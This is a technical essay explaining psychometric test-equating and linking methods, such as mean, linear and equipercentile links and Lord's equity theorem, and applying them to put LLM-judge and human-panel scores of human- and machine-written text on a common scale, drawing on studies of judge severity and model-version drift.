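# Test equating methods for comparing human and machine outputs on a shared quality scale

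## Scoring human and machine text on one scale

Testing organisations use statistical methods called equating to make scores from different versions of an exam interchangeable. An exam board cannot make its May and October papers exactly equally hard, so it adjusts the marks until a 70 stands for the same performance in both months. Testers have also developed methods for a related problem, in which equally able groups of candidates score differently because of a particular question or examiner.

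People and language models now write answers to the same questions, and human readers or other models grade all the answers on one scale. When a student's essay and a model's essay both get 4 out of 6, we can conclude that they are equally good only if a 4 represents the same quality whoever wrote the text. Grading them on the same scale does not guarantee this.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares physicians' answers to representative health conversations with answers from several models. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated 3,500 responses from the physicians and models on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the physicians across the criteria. The model's answers may have been better, but a panel that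 gave extra credit for length, for example, could produce the same ranking from answers of equal medical quality. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which answers came from doctors. Bias in such ratings can matter a good deal because more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. It would probably affect later models too, since OpenAI turns physicians' reviews of model answers into the rubrics it uses to measure its models.

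### Who or what assigns the score

The oldest kind of evaluator is the human rater, who reads a text and scores it using a rubric, a list of criteria that describes what earns each score. A panel is a group of raters whose scores together serve as the reference for everyone else's.

An automated scoring engine is a program that predicts the score a human rater would give an essay, usually for one exam or one essay question. A testing company fits it to essays people have already scored. Those essays typically come from students, so nobody has tuned the engine for machine-written essays.

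An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts. The prompt usually contains the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may take texts singly, in pairs or in lists, and can return an explanation with its score. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe how developers use LLM judges to evaluate systems, improve models during training, and label or generate data. Social scientists also use them. In the randomized experiment behind *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the researchers graded participants' written answers with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and graded a random sample by hand as a check. According to Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, LLM judges are also replacing older scoring engines, often based on agreement statistics alone.

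A reward model also gives a text a number, but nobody prompts it with a rubric. Its developers collect pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, and train the model to give the preferred response the higher number. In the usual set-up, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Only the difference between them enters the formula. Adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on a 1-to-6 rubric until someone works out the correspondence. Developers use reward models mainly to train other models, which learn to write whatever earns a high reward.

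### Testing roles and their counterparts

To borrow methods from testing, one has to decide what plays the part of the candidate, the question and the examiner.

| In testing | In text scoring | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Text | One essay |
| Group of examinees | Source | Human-written or machine-written |
| Item (a question on the test) | Rubric criterion | Organisation, accuracy |
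| Rater or test form | Evaluator | A panel, an LLM judge |
| Ability | Quality of the text | Quality of argument |

An evaluator can be compared to a test form or to an examiner, and both comparisons are useful. A panel and an LLM judge that score the same 400 essays resemble two forms of a test taken by the same 400 people, so the task is to convert scores on one form into scores on the other. They also resemble two examiners, one of whom may be harsher. An LLM judge is more like a test form than a human examiner is, because its maker can replace it overnight. When Sunkavalli had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, score the same Brazilian exam essays, the newer version's scores were 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale.

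Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) present a similar scheme in *Rating the Raters*. They call a model a "judge" when it grades text written by other models and a "rater" when it grades text written by people. A model that grades both kinds of text side by side fills both roles, and "LLM judge" here refers to either one.

The analogy with testing is weakest for examinees, because testing statistics mostly assume that they are separate people who each add new information. One model can write thousands of texts in an afternoon, all with the same habits and blind spots. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models each write about twenty data science projects, which the other six then marked. The average mark for a first attempt ranged from 4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. With differences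 that large, the average for "machine-written projects" depends mostly on which models are in the sample.

A standard correction from survey sampling puts a size on the problem. If n texts come in batches of m per model, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between models, the sample carries about as much information on machine text in general as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent texts. Take 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, with ρ = 0.5. The formula gives about 20. Someone who only wants to know about those ten models can ignore this, but a claim about machine writing as such cannot rest on the 1,000.

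Rating criteria are also an imperfect match for test items. An examinee answers each question on a test separately, whereas an evaluator usually reads a text once and then scores every criterion, so a good overall impression can carry over from one criterion to the next, which is known as a halo effect. The line between human and machine text is also unclear, because people edit what models draft.

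### Construct, reliability and severity

The construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, and its name does not reliably identify it. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how researchers have assessed "fluency" on SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. The original instructions told human annotators to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale of 1 to 5. A later study asked an LLM judge about grammar, spelling, word choice and sentence structure on a scale of 1 to 3, and another asked which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage". Two sets of "fluency" scores may therefore measure somewhat different things, even if the same writer produced all the text.

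Reliability is whether the same text gets the same score again, from the same evaluator or another one. It is much easier to establish than validity, which is whether the score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers would agree on the result, but it would be a poor measure of how well a pupil writes.

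In one test, Alexander altered a finished project's code to generate random numbers while claiming to download earthquake data, a fault that earns zero overall under the rubric. Six of the seven graders gave the altered project zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave both the altered and original versions 100 per cent on each of three gradings. Repeating the call and averaging the scores is a common precaution with LLM judges, but it does not correct this kind of error. Sunkavalli found that it made scores steadier without making them accurate.

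Severity is an evaluator's tendency to score all texts lower than others do; a lenient evaluator has low severity. Among LLM judges it varies enormously. Sunkavalli had twelve of them score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which carry marks from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points over identical essays. For scale, on four sets of English-language essays that two trained people had each marked, the two people's averages differed by about 1 per cent of the score range, while the LLM judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. (Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people flatters the people, but by a matched measure of spread the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.)

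Most of Sunkavalli's judges were harsher than people. Other researchers have found the opposite, as *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports. Rewording the rubric also changed which judges were harsh on Sunkavalli's English essays, though it made hardly any such difference on the Portuguese ones. So a judge's severity on one task is weak evidence of its severity on another.

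### Why correlation misses an offset

Researchers usually vouch for an LLM judge by reporting how well its scores correlate with human scores. Correlation has a blind spot exactly where severity lies. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient compares how far each text stands from the judge's own average with how far it stands from the panel's own average. Write J for the judge's scores and P for the panel's. For any constant a and any positive b,

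r(a + bJ, P) = r(J, P).

If a judge scored every output two points lower, its average would also fall by two points. Each score's distance from the average would stay the same, and so would the judge's correlation with the human scores. Sunkavalli's twelve judges spanned 219 points in severity, yet their correlations with the human scores were all between .47 and .56.

Current models can also correlate with human graders while marking much lower than they do. Alexander compared the seven graders with teaching assistants on 56 real student projects, marked out of 100. Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, .74, but its marks averaged 41 points lower, so choosing a grader by correlation would have meant failing students whom the assistants passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same correlation, .69, and averaged 10 points lower than the assistants. Haiku 4.5 had the closest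 average, 6 points lower, but the lowest correlation, .46.

Exact agreement is a better guard, since a constant offset destroys it, but it is established only for the texts on which it was measured. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares the reasoning of people and language models, uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers. To test the grader, the experimenters wrote sample answers and had five people mark them independently. The grader matched the human markers on 87.4 per cent of questions, and the markers matched one another on 88.6 per cent. This is a respectable result for answers written by people, but it leaves open whether the grader is equally accurate on answers from language models, which are half of what the benchmark compares.

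### An invented example

The running example uses invented figures. A panel of human raters and one LLM judge each score the same 400 texts, 200 written by people and 200 by machines, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Judge: mean (SD) | Panel: mean (SD) | Judge minus panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human-written texts | 3.6 (0.8) | 3.9 (1.0) | −0.3 |
| 200 machine-written texts | 4.8 (0.5) | 4.2 (0.7) | +0.6 |
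| Machine minus human | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Both evaluators scored the machine-written texts higher, the judge by 1.2 points and the panel by 0.3. The difference between these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. If the texts are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.13 points for the judge's gap and 0.17 for the panel's.

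This judge would pass the usual checks. Its mean over all 400 texts is 4.2 and the panel's is 4.05, so it looks only slightly lenient, because its harshness towards human-written texts offsets much of its generosity towards machine-written ones. Correlation would hardly help. If the judge's scores correlate .60 with the panel's within each source, the correlation over all 400 texts is about .55. It would be about .61 if the judge had found the same 0.3-point gap between the sources as the panel. Few people would notice that difference or trace it to a 0.9-point disagreement about whether humans or machines write better.

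The first question about these figures is whether the two scales can be linked, so that a 4.8 from the judge corresponds to a definite score from the panel. Equating is the strictest form of linking, and the judge's scores may not meet its requirements if the judge disagrees with the panel about individual texts.

A single link between the judge's scores and the panel's may not work for both human and machine texts. To match the panel's average, the judge's average has to go up by 0.3 for human-written texts and down by 0.6 for machine-written ones. If the correction really depends on the source, a single conversion table will give wrong scores for one source or both.

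The gap may arise because the judge overrates machine prose, or because the panel marks it down or misses merits that the judge detects. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers collect human judgments too inconsistently for anyone to assume they are the gold standard. Some of the gap may also be a true difference in quality, which testers call impact. They distinguish impact from differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in scores between groups that are equal on the quality being measured. Telling the two apart requires human and machine texts that are known to be equally good, but the obvious way to find such texts is to ask the panel or the judge, whose ratings are already in question.

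## What equating requires and when a link falls short of it

A link is any rule that converts scores on one test into scores on another. Links differ in what people may do with the converted scores. *A Framework and History for Score Linking* (Holland, 2007) sorts them into three classes: predicting, scale aligning and equating.

Predicting means using one score to make the best guess about another. For example, a student's score on the PSAT, a practice version of the American college admissions test, can be used to predict the student's SAT score a year or so later. Prediction can work even if the two tests measure different things.

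Scale aligning puts two sets of scores on a common scale, usually so that a given score represents the same standing in some reference group. The verbal and maths sections of the SAT are aligned in this way. A student whose maths score is higher than their verbal score did better at maths, relative to the 1990 students whose scores were used to set the scale, but nobody would convert the maths score into a verbal one. When two tests measure similar things but follow different specifications, the alignment is called a concordance. Colleges use a concordance between the SAT and the ACT, based on data from more than 100,000 students who took both tests.

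Equating has a more demanding goal than either. It lets people use scores from the two tests interchangeably for any purpose, as if everyone had taken the same test.

### Five requirements

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out five requirements that a link has to meet to count as equating:

1. **Same construct.** Both tests measure the same quality.
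2. **Equal reliability.** Both measure it with the same precision.
3. **Symmetry.** Converting from Y to X exactly undoes converting from X to Y.
4. **Equity.** Examinees have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
5. **Population invariance.** The conversion is the same whichever group of examinees supplies the data.

None of these requirements was new in 2000. Equity comes from a 1980 book by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Population invariance had been disputed earlier. In 1951 John Flanagan called comparability that holds for every group "strictly and logically impossible", but twenty years later William Angoff insisted that a conversion should be "independent of the individuals from whom the data were drawn". Credit for the rest is unsettled. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a note on Dorans and Holland's list, reports that other writers had credited Lord with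 four of the five. It also treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement.

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, adds that examinees must take both tests under the same conditions and that the tests' reliabilities must be high as well as equal. He describes the requirements as aspirations that no testing programme is likely to meet perfectly.

### Lord's equity result

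Lord gave equity an exact meaning using the true score, the average an examinee would get over endless independent repetitions of a test. For a text, it is the average over endless rescorings by the same evaluator. (It is not the text's true quality. If a judge always gives long answers an extra half point, the half point never averages out and so belongs to the judge's true score.)

Suppose we convert a judge's scores to the panel's scale. Equity requires that, among texts with any given true panel score, the converted scores have the same distribution as the panel's own scores. This means the average, the spread and the chance of getting a 6 by luck must all match.

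Lord showed that real tests cannot meet this standard. The conversion is a single fixed table, and it would have to reproduce the panel's scatter at every level of quality. Stretching the table until the scatter is right for weak texts will generally make it wrong for strong ones. This problem disappears in two cases. Perfectly reliable scores would have no scatter to reproduce, but no such scores exist. If the two tests are already identical in every statistical respect, the scatter matches without any conversion. This is the basis for the saying, repeated in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (Brennan, 2010), that equating is either impossible or unnecessary.

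In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden (2019) found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof of the equity theorem. The theorem still holds because it follows from test scores being discrete. But van der Linden also showed that if the problem is relaxed modestly, the opposite is true, and any two tests of the same ability can be equated, however unreliable or unequal in length. He had earlier proposed using a different conversion at each level of ability. Moses thinks this probably breaks other requirements, since two people with the same score on the same test could get different converted scores. Even the relaxed theorem assumes that both tests measure the same ability, which is doubtful when one "test" is a language model and the other is a group of people.

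In practice psychometricians settle for less. Write X for the judge's score, Y for the panel's, e(X) for the converted score and τ for the panel's true score. First-order equity requires only that the averages match:

E[e(X) | τ] = τ, for every τ.

Second-order equity requires the spreads to match as well:

Var[e(X) | τ] = Var[Y | τ], for every τ.

Brennan worked out when these hold. Take a straight-line link that gives the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the panel's, and assume both evaluators measure the same thing. The link satisfies first-order equity if the two are equally reliable, where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. Otherwise its slope is off by a factor of

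√(reliability of X / reliability of Y).

If the judge's reliability is .90 and the panel's is .64, the factor is 1.19. When a text's true score is one point above or below average, the judge scores it 1.19 points above or below, on average. Good writers would therefore tend to score higher with the judge than with the panel.

A slope based on true scores removes this error whatever the reliabilities, but then second-order equity fails. With the same figures, if error is equally large at every level, the converted scores have only about a fifth of the panel's error variance. Weak writers now have a reason to prefer the panel. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a study of whether American school tests could be linked, reports the traditional advice that an examinee who expects to do badly and is willing to gamble should take the less reliable test, where luck counts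 for more.

When the conversion is nonlinear, even equal reliability does not guarantee either kind of equity, though both are more nearly met as reliability rises. Brennan therefore argues for high reliability as well as equal reliability.

### The judge and the panel against each requirement

An LLM judge and a human panel that use the same rubric may still measure different constructs, because they may weigh the criteria differently. Correlation is more useful for checking this than for detecting severity. Random error lowers the correlation between two evaluators even when they measure the same thing, so the standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the running example, the judge and the panel correlate .60 within each source. With reliabilities of .90 for the judge and .64 for the panel, the corrected correlation is .60/√(.90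 × .64), or .79, whereas two evaluators of the same construct should have a corrected correlation near 1. For random error alone to explain the raw correlation of .60, the panel's reliability would have to be as low as .40, rather than .64.

For comparison, when Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, scores on the old and new 8th-grade mathematics tests correlated at .81 among 596 students. The National Research Council called this correlation high but still took it as a sign that the tests differed substantively. Sunkavalli's judges all fell well below .81 on the Brazilian essays.

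Equal reliability is easier to arrange, because a researcher can add raters to the panel. If a single rater's reliability is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = .5, four raters reach .80 and nine reach .90. The judge's reliability is less clear. A judge may give nearly the same score each time it gets the same prompt, but a quite different score when somebody rewords the rubric. Whether the variation from rewording counts as error depends on what the scores are for, and Moses notes that the field has no single framework for measurement error.

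Researchers can make the conditions fairly similar by giving the judge and the panel the same instructions and hiding each text's source from both. Human raters will still get tired and remember earlier texts, whereas the judge can score each text unaffected by earlier ones. Scoring texts is easier than testing students in one respect, because a text does not change between readings, while a student who takes two tests may be tired by the second or have learnt something from the first.

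Symmetry depends on the formula and not on the evaluators, so anyone can have it by choosing a symmetric one.

Of the equating requirements, equity is the one the running example most plainly fails. On the raw scores, someone submitting a machine-written text would choose the judge, which scores such texts 0.6 points higher than the panel does, and someone submitting a human-written text would choose the panel. Adding or subtracting a constant cannot remove both preferences. A linear conversion could match the panel's average for both sources, but its slope would have to be 0.25, which would shrink the judge's scores to a quarter of their spread and leave almost no difference between the scores of good and poor essays.

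Population invariance is also doubtful, because the two sources need corrections in opposite directions. Holland points out that a failure of invariance can be a sign that the tests measure different constructs.

### Regression is prediction

A tempting way to convert the judge's scores is to run a regression of the panel's scores on them and use the fitted line. For the 200 human-written texts the line is

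predicted panel score = 3.9 + 0.60 × (1.0 / 0.8) × (judge's score − 3.6),

where 0.60 is the correlation, 1.0 and 0.8 are the standard deviations, and 3.9 and 3.6 are the means. A link that matches means and standard deviations leaves out the 0.60, and the difference is large away from the average:

| Judge's score | Matched to the panel's mean and SD | Predicted by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
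| 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Regression pulls every score towards the mean. The standard deviation is 0.6 for the predictions and 1.0 for the panel's actual scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the panel gives about 11 of the 200 texts a 5.5 or better, and the regression gives fewer than one on average. A prize committee that replaced the panel with predicted scores and kept its threshold would award almost no prizes.

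Regression isn't symmetric either. A judge's score of 5.2 predicts a panel score of 5.1, but a panel score of 5.1 predicts a judge's score of only 4.2. Edward Thorndike and Arthur Otis argued in 1922 that regression was an unsatisfactory way to make scores comparable.

The shrinkage is appropriate when the aim is to predict the panel's score. A very high score from the judge partly reflects luck and the judge's own taste, so the best prediction of the panel's score is more moderate. Prediction can also use any other helpful information, including the source of the text. A regression with source as a predictor would reproduce the panel's average for human texts and its average for machine texts, but it would do so by giving different predictions to a human text and a machine text with the same score from the judge. The predictions would also reproduce any prejudice in the panel.

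### The class of link within reach

On this evidence, an LLM judge and a panel can at best reach a concordance, which is a form of scale aligning. Even a concordance would require a shared rubric, similar reliabilities and a corrected correlation much closer to 1 than .79. A weaker link has a precedent in handwriting scoring. In 1914, American educators were working out how to convert between two competing scoring methods, using samples that people had judged by both. One proposal was to multiply each set of scores so that its mean came to 50. Truman Kelley showed that this could give absurd results and proposed matching the standard deviations too. Holland does not count even Kelley's version as equating, because the two methods were too different to be forms of one test. He classes it with the scaling of tests that measure different constructs, where a converted score shows only where something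 stands in a reference group. The same limit applies to a judge and a panel that disagree about what makes a text good.

### Uncommon Measures

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests of reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested statistically linking the tests that states and schools already used, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this was feasible. The links were meant to put every student's score on one scale, or on that of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know.

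The committee said no to both. Reducing the number of tests did not help much either, unless the tests were already very similar. The committee observed that someone can always compute a link, even between a reading test and a mathematics test, but the result may mean nothing. It said that a link can be weakened by differences in the tests' content, format, margins of error, uses and consequences.

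Its doubts rested partly on earlier attempts to link tests. The most successful was the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which linked eight reading tests with reasonable accuracy and cost about a million dollars. The links were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups, and the tests had changed so much by publication that the results were obsolete. In a 1998 study of four states, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an individual student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. In the running example, the panel scores of the human-written texts have a standard deviation of 1.0, so an interval that wide would span almost 2 points.

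Two of the committee's other cases carry over fairly well to LLM judges. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests, which had consequences attached, than on NAEP, which had none. A link made at the start therefore went out of date as teaching came to fit the state test. The same could happen when a developer trains a model to score well with a particular judge. California considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests, with money for schools that scored well. Many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best suited their curriculum, and the state dropped the plan. A developer free to choose among "linked" judges could likewise pick the one that best suited its model.

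### A weaker link for a stated use

Studies linking different tests continued to proliferate despite the committee's verdict, and Dorans was responding to them in *Uncommon Measures Revisited* (2020). Some defenders of these studies reply that having no link is often worse. *Most Measures are Still Uncommon* (2018), for example, describes a scenario in India in which linking dissimilar tests is better than not linking them. Even equating between forms of one test falls short of the ideal, as the Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) acknowledges. In its example, two carefully equated forms give nearly the same average, but the share of students who pass a cut-off of 200 differs by 5 percentage points because one form has no raw score that converts to exactly 200.

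The National Research Council advised developers to state what a link is for and then set a target for accuracy, such as a standard error below 0.05 standard deviations for a district's average, or the correct classification of 95 per cent of students. A link can meet the first kind of target but not the second. North Carolina's link to NAEP, based on 2,824 students, predicted statewide averages with only modest error, but it was unsuitable for individual students because different ethnic groups needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) likewise ties how comparable tests need to be to how they are used.

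A modest link between a judge and a panel may be good enough to estimate the panel's average on a new batch of texts from the same source. Comparing the average scores of human and machine writers is harder, because if the link favours one source, all of that source's texts carry the same error, and scoring more of them will not reduce it.

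## Computing a link between an LLM judge and a human panel

To compute a link, we need to separate differences between the evaluators from differences between the texts they scored. If an LLM judge averages 3.6 on one set of essays and a human panel averages 3.9 on another, the panel may be more lenient, or its essays may be better. Psychometricians solve this problem by controlling who takes which test.

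### Who scores which texts

Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, describes three designs, including the single-group and equivalent-groups designs. In a single-group design, the same people take both tests, so any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the tests. In an equivalent-groups design, each person takes one test, chosen at random, so the two groups differ in ability only by chance.

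The third design is for groups that may differ in ability, such as the May and October candidates for an exam. Each group takes its own test, and both answer a shared set of questions called the anchor. Their scores on the anchor show how much of the difference between the groups' test scores is due to ability. This works only if the anchor relates to each test in the same way in both groups, which nobody can check directly because neither group took the other's test. Moses repeats the usual advice that an anchor should resemble the whole test in content and difficulty, and contain at least 20 questions or 20 per cent of the test.

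Exam boards can rarely use a single-group design, since few candidates will sit two exams. The design is easy to use for text scoring, because a judge and a panel can both score the same texts. It also lets us calculate how well their scores correlate, and it needs fewer texts for the same precision. In the running example, if both score the same 200 human-written texts, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.06. If each scored a separate random batch of 200, the standard error would be 0.09, and reducing it to 0.06 would take about 480 texts per evaluator.

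An anchor is still useful when a single-group design is impossible, for example when last year's panel has disbanded and this year's panel is scoring new essays.

Whichever design we use, the link holds only for the panel that supplied the scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries in SummEval. The judge's scores correlated between .43 and .61 with those of three experts, but only .03 to .07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the difference. The usual linking formulas do not use the correlation, so their results would not show how weakly the judge's scores track a panel's.

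### Mean, linear and equipercentile links

Write x for the judge's score, μ_J and σ_J for the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores, and μ_P and σ_P for the panel's. A mean link adds the same amount to every score:

e(x) = x + (μ_P − μ_J).

A linear link also matches the standard deviations:

e(x) = μ_P + (σ_P / σ_J) × (x − μ_J).

For the human-written texts in the running example, the mean link adds 0.3. The linear link is

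panel equivalent = 3.9 + 1.25 × (judge's score − 3.6),

where 1.25 is 1.0 divided by 0.8. A 4.5 from the judge becomes 4.8 under the mean link and about 5.0 under the linear one. A linear link can run off the end of the scale. Here it turns a 6 from the judge into 6.9, on a scale that stops at 6.

An equipercentile link matches ranks. If a 4 from the judge is better than about two-thirds of the judge's scores, its equivalent is whatever panel score is better than two-thirds of the panel's. With F for the share of texts at or below a given judge score, and G for the same share on the panel's scale,

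e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)).

Suppose both evaluators give only whole scores. The judge gives 15 of the human-written texts a 2, 75 a 3, 85 a 4 and 25 a 5. The panel gives 18 a 2, 47 a 3, 82 a 4, 43 a 5 and 10 a 6. (These counts reproduce the means and standard deviations of the running example.)

| Judge's score | Texts | Percentile rank | Equipercentile link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 3.75 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
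| 3 | 75 | 26.25 | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 85 | 66.25 | 4.32 | 4.40 |
| 5 | 25 | 93.75 | 5.44 | 5.65 |

To convert the judge's 4, we count the 90 texts it scored lower and, by convention, half of the 85 it scored 4. That makes 132.5 out of 200, a percentile rank of 66.25. We then find the panel score with the same rank. The panel gave 65 texts a 2 or a 3, so we need another 67.5 of the 82 texts it scored 4. By the same convention, we treat those 82 as spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, so the equivalent panel score is 3.5 + 67.5/82, or 4.32.

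The two links nearly agree except at the top of the scale, where the equipercentile link stays within the panel's maximum of 6. But it also has more sampling error. Albano notes that an equipercentile link estimates a separate value for every score point, while a mean link estimates one number and a linear link two. In the table, the equivalent of a judge's 5 depends mainly on the 25 texts the judge scored 5 and the 53 the panel scored 5 or 6. Testers therefore smooth the score distributions before linking or smooth the conversion afterwards. Both methods reduce random error but add a little bias. If the two distributions have similar shapes, a linear link gives nearly the same results with less data.

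### Linking twelve judges to human scores

Sunkavalli tried these links on the twelve real judges, which came from four providers. On the Brazilian essays, their severity spanned 219 points out of 1,000, from Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient, to Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, while their correlations with the human scores stayed between .47 and .56. The study covers 2,377 essays, including 1,400 English-language school essays. The judges normally scored each essay three times, for about $460 in total, but one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the English essays. Students wrote all the essays, so the study does not test whether judges treat machine-written text differently.

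To measure how much linking helps, Sunkavalli repeatedly sampled up to 100 Brazilian essays as anchors, fitted a link for each judge, and tested it on 400 other essays. The table gives the error for links fitted on 100 anchors, measured as root mean square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Link | Error on new essays (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
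| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 178 |

A mean offset needs very few anchor essays. Ten reduced the error to 167, and thirty reduced it to 162. The difference between the mean and linear links was too small to distinguish from chance.

Equipercentile linking, the most flexible method, did worst, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. Human totals on this exam go up in steps of 40 points, so there are 26 possible totals, and 100 anchor essays average fewer than four per total. A link fitted to so few essays will partly reflect chance variation in the sample.

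Overfitting is probably not the main reason, though. Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, which makes one standard deviation about 180 points. The judges' correlations with the human scores average about .515. Even with unlimited data, a line that matches the human mean and standard deviation would have an error of

σ_P × √(2(1 − r)) ≈ 177,

while a regression would have an error of

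σ_P × √(1 − r²) ≈ 154.

These are almost exactly the errors in the table for the equipercentile and linear links. A line that matched standard deviations would need a correlation of about .63 to have an error as low as 154, and none of the twelve judges had a correlation that high. So what Sunkavalli calls linear equating was probably regression, which had the smallest error because it shrinks the scores, whereas the equipercentile link restored the full spread of the human scores.

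A British study, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), shows the same trade-off. Three models marked 761 psychology assignments from three universities. The models' marks varied less than the human marks, with standard deviations 46 to 83 per cent as large. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points out of 100. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised the error to 7.6, because it made the mistakes larger too. If we choose a link only by its error on new texts, we will tend to choose one that narrows the spread of the scores, even when we need the panel's full range.

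No method brought the error close to zero, since a conversion cannot fix disagreements about individual essays. Some of the remaining error lies in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites that do not identify who marked each essay. The English essays, which had two trained markers, allow a fairer test. Sunkavalli had predicted that the judges would match human accuracy, but on three of the four sets even the best judge's error was larger than the difference between the two markers.

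A single offset also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These gaps exaggerate the problem, because an essay with a very high human score probably owes part of it to luck, and a second marker would tend to score it lower too. Sunkavalli removed this effect on the English essays by sorting them by one person's marks and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they did not on a third, and they stretched it on the last. So whether a constant offset is adequate depends on the exam.

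### Pass marks and rankings

Errors of this size matter most at a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 points and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheap and very harsh judge. Without a link, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays, judged against the human scores, and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After a mean offset based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. The linear link gave the same rates, and the equipercentile link gave 14 per cent for each error.

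The equipercentile link therefore misclassified slightly more essays than the offset, 28 per cent against 26, but its errors cancelled out and the overall pass rate was right. With the offset, the pass rate was 6 points too high. The equipercentile link is therefore better here for estimating how many students will pass, despite its larger average error. All of these links are poor for individual students, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

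Human markers make such errors much less often. On one of the English sets, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, Sunkavalli treated one trained marker's decisions as correct. The other marker wrongly failed 4 per cent of all the essays, while the median LLM judge wrongly failed 66 per cent when its scores were not linked to the human scores.

Linking seems to matter less when the aim is to choose the best judge. Sunkavalli predicted that correcting for severity would change how the judges rank by agreement with human scores. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was .029 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, and chance alone could produce swaps of up to .107. The test could detect only differences above about .11, so smaller effects remain possible.

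### Linking criteria separately

A rubric with five criteria can be linked on the total score or on each criterion separately. Separate links are worthwhile only if the five scores carry separate information, and a halo effect would reduce that information. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains among a judge's criterion scores after a many-facet Rasch model has accounted for essay quality and judge severity.

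The judges' leftover correlation averaged .26 on the Brazilian essays, compared with .15 for trained markers on two sets of English essays, but the difference could come from the exams rather than the evaluators. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human markers, and the median judge showed less halo than either person. Its leftover correlation was .19 on one set, where the two people had .36 and .47, and .37 on the other, where they had .53 and .59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person.

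Sunkavalli regards the question as open, for good reasons. The same human markers' figures were much lower when the model was fitted to them alone, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first, and might not have run it if the judges had looked good.

Asking for each criterion in a separate call partly remedies halo. When Sunkavalli did this, the median leftover correlation among six cheap judges fell from .31 to .16. The extra calls are worth paying for if students will see the individual scores.

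### When the model changes

A link describes one version of a judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and severity changed by more than chance would explain in all five pairs.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
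| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

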